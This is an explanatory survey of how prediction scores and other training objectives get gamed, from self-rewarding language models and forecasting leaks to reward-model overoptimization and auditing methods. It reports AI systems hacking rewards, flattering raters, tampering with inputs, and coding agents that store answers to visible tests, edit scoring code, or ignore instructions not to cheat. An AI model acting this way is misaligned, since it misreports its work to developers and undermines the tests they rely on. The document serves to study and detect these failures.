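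Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, measured a severe partial collapse. They trained a text model to predict its own codes for missing words, and trained an image model in a similar way for comparison. A gap in a sentence often has several reasonable fillings. The best single prediction under squared error is the average of their codes, as with the blurred storm forecasts, and the remaining loss is the variance around that average. Unlike a weather forecaster, an encoder can reduce this variance by giving the different fillings nearly the same code.

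On held-out sentences, the text model's effective rank was about 4.66 early in training, similar to the image model's. After about 9,300 steps, it briefly spiked and then dropped to 1.57. The estimated variance of the target codes fell from 0.0116 to 0.0012, although the sentences were just as ambiguous as before. On the training sentences, the effective rank rose to about 500, so an auditor who measured it only there would have missed the collapse. The same pattern appeared in five runs on different samples of text.

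In a separate test with more training text, a classifier using the model's codes did no better than guessing. It scored 50.0% on film reviews with two possible labels and 33.3% on sentence pairs with three. BERT, an older model trained to give probabilities for missing words, scored 81.9% and 59.7%. BERT can give each possible word its own probability, so its training did not reward merging them.

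### Language models that agree with themselves

Developers have tried to improve language models without answer keys by rewarding them for confidence or consistency. These rewards resemble prediction scores, except that the model writes the text it is scored on. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards on a 1.7B model learning mathematics. In the table, π is the model's distribution over the next word and U is the uniform distribution.

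| Reward | Formula for one answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if it matches the model's most common answer, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average of KL(U‖π) | Slow decline |
| Low entropy | −Average of H(π) | Repetitive text |
| Log probability | Average of log π(chosen word) | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of π(chosen word) | Very short answers |

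The log probability reward is log loss with the sign reversed, applied to the model's own words. A model can raise it by repeating a phrase, since repetition is easy to predict. Using the product of the words' probabilities as the reward favors short outputs. If each word has a probability of 0.9, ten words score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003.

These rewards can work well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7B mathematics model on majority votes among 32 of its own answers. At best, its accuracy on new problems was about double the starting value. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, a large collection called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by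 the same final answer to almost every problem.

A language model can produce the equivalent of a constant code by giving the same answer to every question, since its answers then always match. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes over its own answers reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

The outcome depends heavily on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting gave lasting gains only to models that had already trained on a lot of mathematics. A general 3B model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Even the most stable settings that He and colleagues found through careful tuning collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

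### Why wrong votes can still help

For a single question, majority voting only strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. He et al. showed that if each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using the log probability reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

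This makes the early gains puzzling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which voting raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%, so it must have corrected many wrong majorities. The paper attributes this to the way questions in a batch affect one another. In a typical batch, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer, and the rest comes from the other questions. Labels that are wrong in unrelated ways push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels push it in a common direction. In one batch, the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

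They then reversed 30% of the correctness labels in two ways. Reversing them at random multiplied the expected update by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 but didn't change its direction. Reversing them by a rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, ruined the direction.

This fits the later collapse. Answering "0" to everything is an error that all the questions share, so once a model starts doing it, the wrong labels no longer cancel. A developer therefore can't judge from the error rate alone whether voting is safe. Wilson and colleagues found no drift toward shared errors at the checkpoints they examined, although training on correct answers still eventually produced better majority answers.

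Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when performance peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. *Co-rewarding* labels each question with the model's answers to a rephrased version, or takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model, the same idea as a slow target encoder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys such safeguards and concludes that they reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. If a task has a check that the model can't influence, such as running a program on test cases, using it removes that tie.

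### Forecasters that choose their questions

A forecaster's gain from picking easy questions depends on how the score treats the ones it skips. Suppose it faces 100 questions, half about events with a probability of 95% and half about events with a probability of 60%, and it knows these probabilities. The table shows its average expected squared error under three rules for skipped questions.

| Score for a skipped question | Answers everything | Skips the harder half |
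|---|---|---|
| None (left out of the average) | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.524 |

If skipped questions don't count, the forecaster can cut its error by two thirds without learning anything. Scoring each skipped question as 0.25 removes this incentive for a forecaster that knows the true probabilities. It would get the same score by answering 50%, and no honest forecast has a higher expected error. An overconfident forecaster might still gain by skipping. If it gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time, its expected error is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for skipping them.

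Developers who train language models to forecast face this choice whenever a model fails to give a usable probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes penalties of both 1 and 0.25, and presents 0.25 as a way to avoid training collapse. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a penalty of 1. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) treats an unusable answer as an equal probability for every outcome, which extends the 0.25 rule to questions with more than two outcomes.

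The developers can also choose the questions themselves and leave out the easy ones. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a forecasting agent on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It keeps only questions whose market price was between 10% and 90% when the agent had to answer. If those prices were accurate, even a perfectly calibrated trader would have an expected squared error between 0.09 and 0.25 on each question, so an average score near zero would be suspicious. But this selection gives the agent little practice with rare events, which can matter a great deal.

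When a model writes its own practice questions, developers can reward it for writing hard ones. In R-Zero, one model sets problems for another and gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. This discourages trivial problems, but the solver still learns from the majority vote among its own answers, so it can be rewarded for a wrong answer that it gives often.

### Training questions that give away their answers

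Training needs known outcomes, so forecasting questions for training usually concern past events. The leaks that Paleka and colleagues documented in tests can therefore occur in training too, where they do more damage because the model earns reward for exploiting them. *Do Your Own Research* uses only questions that closed after the release of its underlying model, and its test questions resolve later than all its training questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), another system for training forecasting agents, argues that a proper score rewards honest forecasts, provided that nothing beyond the permitted, dated information reveals the outcome. A news page updated after the event but still carrying its old date would violate this condition.

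Training can also leak answers through the reward. On a fixed set of past questions, every event either happened or didn't, so the forecasts with the lowest loss are all 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved squared error by 5% to 10% in earlier work, but warns that long training can push forecasts towards these extremes, which it treats as a sign that the model isn't really searching and reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, raise the possibility that a model learns to write explanations that fit the known outcome instead of weighing the evidence available at the time.

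*FutureWorld* avoids these leaks by training an agent on events that haven't happened yet, so neither the agent's memory nor a search engine can contain the answers. The agent makes its forecasts, and the developers wait for the outcomes and then train it on the results. Over eight consecutive days of training, its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. However, the developers can train only as fast as events resolve, which favours questions with quick answers.

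## Comparing prediction scores with other gamed objectives

AI systems also game objectives unrelated to prediction. Researchers have classified these failures in several ways, and the classification matters because the right fix depends on the type of failure.

### Six causes of reward hacking

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that reward hacking has general causes and does not just reflect individual designers' mistakes. They described six causes and illustrated two with a robot that cleans an office. Each of the six has a counterpart among prediction failures, though some matches are loose.

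- Partially observed goals. The robot earns reward for seeing no messes, so it closes its eyes. An agent that tapes over its own lens to make its next observation predictable does much the same thing.
- Complicated systems. The more parts a system has, the more likely it is that one of them contains an exploitable bug. The collapse in ALFWorld fits only loosely. The small prediction reward and the division by the group's spread each worked as intended, and the failure came from combining them.
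- Abstract rewards. A reward may depend on a concept that a neural network has learned, and the network may give absurdly high values to odd inputs. Representation collapse also involves a learned network inside the objective, but no odd input is necessary, because the targets themselves become trivial.
- Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Similarly, among the models for tabular data that De Melo Costa and colleagues trained, those with the lowest prediction loss had the least useful codes.
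- Feedback loops. A system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still. A video site that promotes whatever it expects people to watch creates the same loop. A false forecast of a bank run needs no loop, since publishing it once can be enough.
- Environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent could tamper with it. The delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, is the nearest counterpart.

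These causes overlap, and Amodei and colleagues describe feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law. The news recommender has at least three of them. Its operators observe clicks but not whether the news serves readers well, accurate click prediction can stop correlating with good service, and the recommender's choices shape its later data. The list is therefore more useful for checking a system than for classifying failures.

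### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. They write *G* for the goal and *M* for the measure.

In the **regressional** kind, *M* = *G* + noise, so anyone who selects for a high *M* also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The winner of a forecasting contest is usually lucky as well as skilled. If skill and luck vary equally among the entrants and both follow bell curves, about half of the winner's lead over the average should reflect skill. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is mild, because choosing the winner is still better than choosing at random.

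In the **extremal** kind, optimization leads to conditions in which the usual relationship no longer holds, just as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The ALFWorld collapse fits this kind well. During ordinary attempts at a chore, an agent that can predict what it will find in a drawer probably does better, but an agent that repeats one command for 50 steps predicts perfectly and never succeeds at the chore.

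In the **causal** kind, an intervention changes the relationship. A model of wind speed may show where to build windmills, but enough windmills will change the wind. A published forecast of a bank run also changes what it describes. In one subtype, metric manipulation, the intervention changes only the measure, as when a teacher rewrites grades. The bank run forecast does not fit this subtype, because it changes what depositors do and the score correctly records the result.

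In the **adversarial** kind, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A bettor who started a wildfire to win a bet on it would be a similar case. But many prediction failures involve no adversary. In unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training copied learners that happened to have easier targets, and those learners didn't need goals of their own.

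Suppose models are scored by log loss and the goal is a model close to the truth, so that *G* = −KL. The expected score is *M* = −(H + KL), which differs from *G* only by the entropy H. On fixed data H is the same for every model, so *M* and *G* rank models identically, apart from sampling error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant selects the same outputs as the true reward, so selecting harder on the proxy does not systematically lower the true reward.

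If the system can change H, the difference is no longer constant, and reducing it becomes another way to raise the score, as in the two rooms. This does not fit the regressional model well, because the system controls the difference, whereas in that model the difference is random noise. It need not be extremal either, since a still room can be ordinary.

Goodhart effects also differ in how much harm they do. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed, and that long tails, meaning a relatively high chance of very large discrepancies, favour harm. A forecaster that skips hard questions improves its score without becoming worse at forecasting,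 so the effect is weak. The effect in the ALFWorld collapse was strong, because the agent lost an ability it had acquired.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and *J*₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

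*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If they reward the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one, as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't.

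This second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although that robot cleans less.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If every stochastic policy is available, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that point in different directions rank some pair of policies differently. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always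 an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The two-room example fits this definition if the true reward is how much the agent learns about the lively room. An agent that stays there and learns has a loss of 3 bits a step, while one that moves to the still room has a loss of 0 but learns nothing about the lively one. The score therefore ranks the worse policy higher. If the designer locks the door, the remaining policies differ only in how well they predict the lively room, and the score ranks them correctly. This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that designers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or controlling the optimization.

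The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, while a prediction reward may also depend on what the model has learned so far. To apply them, a designer would have to count the model as part of the state. The definition of hackability is also strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

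ALFWorld shows how training can depart from the written objective. The total prediction reward for an attempt lay between −0.1 and 0.1, while finishing a chore earned 10. Ignoring the penalty for invalid commands, better prediction could offset a loss of at most two percentage points in success, so the written objective was only slightly hackable. The larger models' success rate still fell by about 40 percentage points because the training method rescaled the rewards.

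A later definition of reward hacking would not cover this failure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a proxy as hackable under this definition if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is a sensible test of an objective, but the policy that maximizes the ALFWorld reward would still finish nearly all the chores it could, so a designer also has to check what the training method rewards.

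### Exploiting an objective and tampering with its measurement

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. In reward gaming, the reward function mistakenly gives high reward to unwanted behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that determines the reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the code that calculates its reward. A hypothetical self-driving car tampers with the inputs if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another of their examples, an agent rewarded for moving diamonds to a goal area can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera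 lens.

An agent's observations also change when it turns its head, but this is not tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the world and the agent's inputs outside the range the designers intended. By this test, taping over a lens is tampering, while walking into a still room is exploitation. The boundary is not sharp, though. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a form of gaming, and Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle penalize all tampering if the state recorded its effects.

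### The noisy TV problem

If rewarding accuracy leads an agent to seek out predictable situations, a designer might reward prediction error instead, so that the agent goes where its model predicts poorly. This makes the agent explore, but it can get stuck on random input, a failure known as the noisy TV problem.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for prediction errors in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no game points and no signal that a game had ended. At each step, a network predicted features of the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the squared error of that prediction was the agent's reward. The network trained on the same data, so familiar situations gradually gave less reward.

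The curiosity-driven agent did surprisingly well, scoring more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games when it used features that reflect what it can affect. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates more complicated patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall, so the agent learned to stay alive. The first SMiRL agents in Doom instead ended episodes quickly because the starting scene was familiar. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits many games because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

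Expected log loss is H + KL, where H is the entropy of the outcomes and KL is the divergence between the true distribution and the model's predictions. Learning can remove only the KL term. If outcomes are random, an agent rewarded for its loss still receives an expected reward of H at every step, even with a perfect model, so it seeks the place with the highest entropy. Burda and colleagues had not seen this behavior in their games, so they built a test for it.

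The researchers tested agents in a nine-room maze, starting them far from a goal worth 1 point. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The same problem can occur without real randomness, because an event may be just as unpredictable to an agent whose model is too weak or that cannot see the event's cause.

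*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking. The reward uses prediction error as a sign of novelty, on the assumption that error falls as the agent sees the same thing again, but the error never falls when the images are random.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and the first proposed solution was to reward reductions in error over time. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a grid of 900 cells, where half the cells are predictable and the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, rewarding raw error left the model with an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, while rewarding reductions in error left it with 2.94. The lowest possible error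 on the random cells is 7.07, so the model rewarded for raw error was about as inaccurate on the predictable cells as a perfect model would be on the random ones.

Neither accuracy nor error measures learning. Given the two rooms, an agent rewarded for accuracy goes to the still room, where its prediction loss is zero, while one rewarded for error goes to the lively room and receives 3 bits a step forever, even after it has learned everything there is to learn. Both rewards depend on how uncertain the current input is, but a measure of learning, such as information gain, has to depend on how the model changes.

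### The boat that circled for points

The boat-racing agent could score well without finishing the race because CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

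The game counted every point correctly. Points probably rise with progress when people race normally, so this is a fairly clear case of extremal Goodhart. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as an intermediate reward that changed the best policy. The method of Ng, Harada and Russell avoids such a change when its conditions hold.

### Over-optimized reward models

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Training the reward model is itself a prediction task on fixed data, where a lower loss means a better fit. Problems arise when the language model, during its own training, finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

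*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that the true reward was known at every stage. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rises in proportion to √*K*, where *K* is the KL divergence of the trained model from the original. At first, doubling the gain therefore requires four times the divergence. The gold reward then peaks and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising.

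*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper describes adversarial Goodhart as unlikely to appear in its experiments, because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

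True reward does not always decline, as the example of the constant offset shows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes cases in which it improves steadily, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers. A large gain in the score can also be useless without being harmful. The paper cites an experiment by Wahi in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

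### Models that flatter raters

Asking people directly avoids the errors of a reward model, but people make errors too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists long-windedness, agreement with the user and invented reasoning among the ways a model can raise its score without giving better answers. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model.

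Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated approval, and it learned to use such behaviour only with the users who rewarded it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that rewards will become harder to specify correctly as models get better at hacking them.

Flattery is harder to detect than an over-optimized reward model. The same paper notes that language models often produce text that a reward model scores highly and people rate badly, so new ratings can reveal that failure. But if people approve of a false answer because it agrees with them, more ratings from similar people will not reveal the error, so someone has to check whether the answer is true.

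### Coding models and their tests

Developers increasingly rely on automated tests to judge code because AI agents write more than anyone can read. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that recent models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing answer. Changing the scoring code is tampering, while writing code that passes correct tests without doing the job is exploitation.

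*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might check sorting into groups, and a hidden one might combine grouping with joining two tables. The written instructions already required everything the hidden tests checked.

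Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in task size, although size explained about a fifth of the variation. One agent was supposed to write a compiler but wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

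Some of this gap probably reflects ordinary bad engineering. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones does not by itself show reward hacking, and uses a separate monitor to confirm cheating. In one experiment, the monitor confirmed cheating in 41% of a 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by making honest success impossible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses the benchmark's problems, explains that one visible test requires a wrong answer. The instructions forbid changing the tests or writing special code for them, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it cannot complete the task. An honest agent will therefore fail a test or report the fault, so passing every test shows that an agent cheated.

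Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. These findings are compatible if stronger models are better both at building working software and at finding a way around a test they cannot pass honestly. Improved hidden-test scores do not imply that a model will refuse to cheat.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that agents reason about fooling the program that grades them and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat. It cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help detect reward hacking, but would miss episodes without a stated rationale. *EvilGenie* (2025) combines hidden tests, AI judges, a check for edited test files and human review to detect reward hacking.

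### The failures side by side

| Intended aim | What earns the score | Cheapest route to a high score | Does greater ability make it worse? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that understands its surroundings | Correct predictions of its next observation | Go somewhere dull and stay there | Unclear: in ALFWorld, the 8B model collapsed before the 4B one, but the 1.7B model collapsed first | Task success, and predictions on inputs the agent did not choose |
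| An agent that explores and learns | Errors in predicting its next observation | Watch random noise | A better model does not help, because noise stays unpredictable | Error that never falls, and poor predictions of learnable things |
| A boat that finishes the race | Points for hitting targets | Circle targets that reappear | Untested, but circling requires good timing | Finishing times |
| Answers that people prefer | A reward model's estimate of preference | Exaggerate features it overrates | More optimization often does, after an initial gain | New human ratings |
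| Honest and useful answers | Raters' approval | Agree with the rater or sound convincing | Probably | Independent checks of the facts |
| Software that works | Passing the visible tests | Store the expected answers or change the tests | Mixed: more cheating on impossible tasks, smaller gaps on possible ones | Hidden tests, records of edits and human review |

### When the measurement is correct

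Several of these failures involve a mistaken measurement, and better measurement would help in each case. A reward model scores a long answer too highly, a rater believes a false answer, or an altered test indicates a success that did not happen.

A prediction score can also be wrong in this way, but it can be gamed even when it is correct. An agent in the still room does predict its next observation perfectly, and a forecaster that frightens depositors does come closer to what happens. A sharper camera, more data or a different strictly proper scoring rule would not remove the problem, because the score correctly measures how close the predictions are to the outcomes. The designer wanted to know how well the system would predict outcomes that it had not made easier to predict.

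The boat's score was also correct, but anyone watching one race can see that hitting targets is different from finishing. The difference is harder to notice with prediction, because the designer asked for accurate predictions and got them. Similarly, if a student switched to an easier exam and earned full marks, checking the marking would find no error. Only a comparison on the same exam would show whether the student had learned more.

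The delusion box is a harder case because the agent falsifies its inputs. If it programs the box to show a blank screen and predicts a blank screen, the comparison between prediction and observation is still correct. Whether the whole measurement is correct depends on what the designer meant to measure. If the objective is only to predict the next input, the agent has met it. But if the input is supposed to report what is happening in the world, the agent has corrupted it, and Everitt and colleagues accordingly classify the delusion box as input tampering. The claim that the measurement can be entirely correct therefore holds for the still room, but it holds for the box only if the designer meant to measure nothing more than prediction of the next input.

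An agent that tampers with its inputs usually loses useful information. Everitt and colleagues note that when the reward function uses the same observations as the agent, the agent has some reason to keep them informative, since it may need the information to earn later rewards. An agent rewarded only for prediction has much less reason to do so. Once the screen is blank, it can predict the next input without any information about the world, though it may still need some to protect itself from damage.

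An auditor can tell whether the agent is using a delusion box or sitting in a still room by adding a second camera that the agent can't alter. With a delusion box, the second camera will show things missing from the agent's input. In a still room, both cameras will show the same unchanging wall, and the auditor will have to ask why the agent went there.

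## Testing and repairing a prediction objective

To find out whether an agent in a room where nothing moves has learned anything, an auditor has to hold the inputs fixed and check whether the agent's predictions improve.

### A five-step audit

The first three steps need only recordings or a simulator, so an auditor can do them before anyone has to go without a forecast or grade a result.

1. **Score the system on frozen inputs that it did not choose.** Before training starts, the auditor records some inputs, keeps them out of training, and scores every later version of the system on them. If the system acts, the recording must include actions, so that each version predicts the results of the same ones. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets a similar condition for measuring a model's progress: the old and new versions must face the same data. Frozen inputs do go out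 of date. A recommender may do badly on last year's news because the world has changed. The auditor can then make a new recording, again without letting the system choose the inputs, and score both versions on that.

2. **Track the entropy of the inputs that the system now meets.** If the entropy has fallen, easier inputs explain part of the fall in loss. The entropy that matters is what remains given everything the system already knows. A clock hand that steps through twelve positions has an entropy of 3.6 bits if the auditor only counts how often each position occurs, but anyone who saw the last position can predict the next one. To get an upper estimate of the remaining entropy, the auditor can train a strong new model on the same kind of inputs and measure its loss on fresh examples, since no model's expected loss is below the entropy.

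3. **Compare the system with a trivial policy.** Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, tested agents on a small map with six randomly moving butterflies. A surprise-minimizing SMiRL agent caught 2.71 per episode on average, compared with 2.29 for a random walk. But a policy of walking to the centre and staying there caught 2.45, so more than a third of SMiRL's advantage over the random walk required no pursuit.

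4. **Withhold forecasts at random.** The system forecasts every case, but people see only a random half of the forecasts. If outcomes differ between the halves, the forecasts have influenced them. The auditor should compare cases with similar forecasts, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose events with high forecasts happen 80% of the time when people see the forecast and 70% when they don't, while events with low forecasts happen 20% and 30% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the overall rate is 50% in both halves, yet publication has made the outcomes easier to predict. Detecting influence can take many cases. With 800 in each half and an event rate near 50%, chance alone often produces a gap of several percentage points. The test also fails if a published forecast affects the withheld cases, as when drivers who avoid one road crowd another.

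5. **Check the aim directly.** Someone has to count the finished chores or find out whether the forecasts helped people to decide. This is often the most expensive step, but the others cannot replace it. Only a separate test, for example, revealed that the model that predicted planetary orbits had not found a sensible law of force.

### An invented example

Suppose a company rewards a warehouse robot for predicting the next event its sensors record. The numbers here are invented. At first, the robot meets four kinds of event, each equally likely whatever came before, so the entropy is 2.0 bits. After a month of training, 89% of events are of one kind and 11% of another, and the entropy has fallen to 0.5 bits.

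| Bits per event | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the events it meets | 2.5 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| Entropy of those events | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Excess loss (KL divergence) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Loss on frozen inputs | 2.5 | 2.6 | +0.1 |

More predictable inputs account for 1.5 of the 1.9 bits gained. The other 0.4 bits come from the robot learning to predict the few events it still meets, but it has become less accurate about the rest. On the frozen inputs, whose entropy is still 2.0 bits, its excess loss has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 bits.

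Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split into learning and steering gives an even less favourable result. On the original inputs, the new model is 0.1 bits worse, so learning has contributed nothing. The change of inputs then lowers the loss by 2.0 bits, from 2.6 to 0.6. This is more than the fall in entropy because the new model also fits the new inputs better than it fits the old ones.

The company still has other checks to make. If a robot parked in an empty aisle, with a model that always expects silence, has a loss of 0.2 bits, then the trained robot predicts worse than one that does nothing. Withholding the trained robot's predictions would be pointless if nobody reads them, but the company should count how many parcels the robot moves. If the robot now works only in a quiet aisle and does the job well there, losing accuracy elsewhere may be acceptable.

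### Rewarding learning progress

If an audit finds that a system has made its inputs easier, the designer can reward improvement in the model instead of accuracy. Schmidhuber's version of this reward, called learning progress, is

reward = *C*(old model, history) − *C*(new model, history),

where *C* is the number of bits a model needs to encode everything the agent has observed. For a model that gives probabilities, this is roughly its total log loss.

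In the lively room, learning that all eight observations are equally likely saves about 0.4 bits per observation. If the history contains 1,000 observations, the agent receives a reward of about 400 bits once and nothing after that. In a still room, it receives a small reward for learning that nothing happens. Schmidhuber describes permanent darkness and a screen of white noise as equally boring, because neither allows further progress.

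Re-encoding the whole history after every update takes a lot of computation, so practical systems use shortcuts. *Phasor Agents* (2026) describes a network of oscillators that signals progress when its average error over a recent period is lower than over the period before. The error is measured on external inputs, so the network can't trigger the signal by simplifying its own internal activity. But the two periods contain different inputs. An agent that could choose its inputs could walk from the lively room to the still one, and its error would fall by about 3 bits without any learning. If only falls in error counted, it could keep triggering the signal by walking back and forth.

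*Phasor Agents* includes a useful control for such signals, delivering the same amount of reward at shuffled times. If the system learns just as well, the original timing carried no useful information about progress.

In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) tested how well measures of learning direct an agent's attention. At each step, the agent chose one of four numbers to sample. One was constant, two varied randomly around a fixed average, and one drifted. A good agent would learn the first three and then mostly sample the drifting one. With simple learners, a reward based on changes in average error between two periods produced this behaviour in only one of twelve settings of the periods' length and overlap.

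The drifting number also shows a limit of rewarding improvement. An agent may have to keep learning just to stop its error from rising, and it earns nothing for that. Linke and colleagues had more success rewarding the size of each change in the learner's estimate, but only if the learner made smaller changes when its errors kept switching between positive and negative. Otherwise, noise kept changing the estimate, and the agent earned reward for watching noise.

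In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) avoid storing old models by training a second network to estimate the previous model's error in each situation. The reward is this estimate minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. For a random picture, the two are about equal on average, so the reward is about zero.

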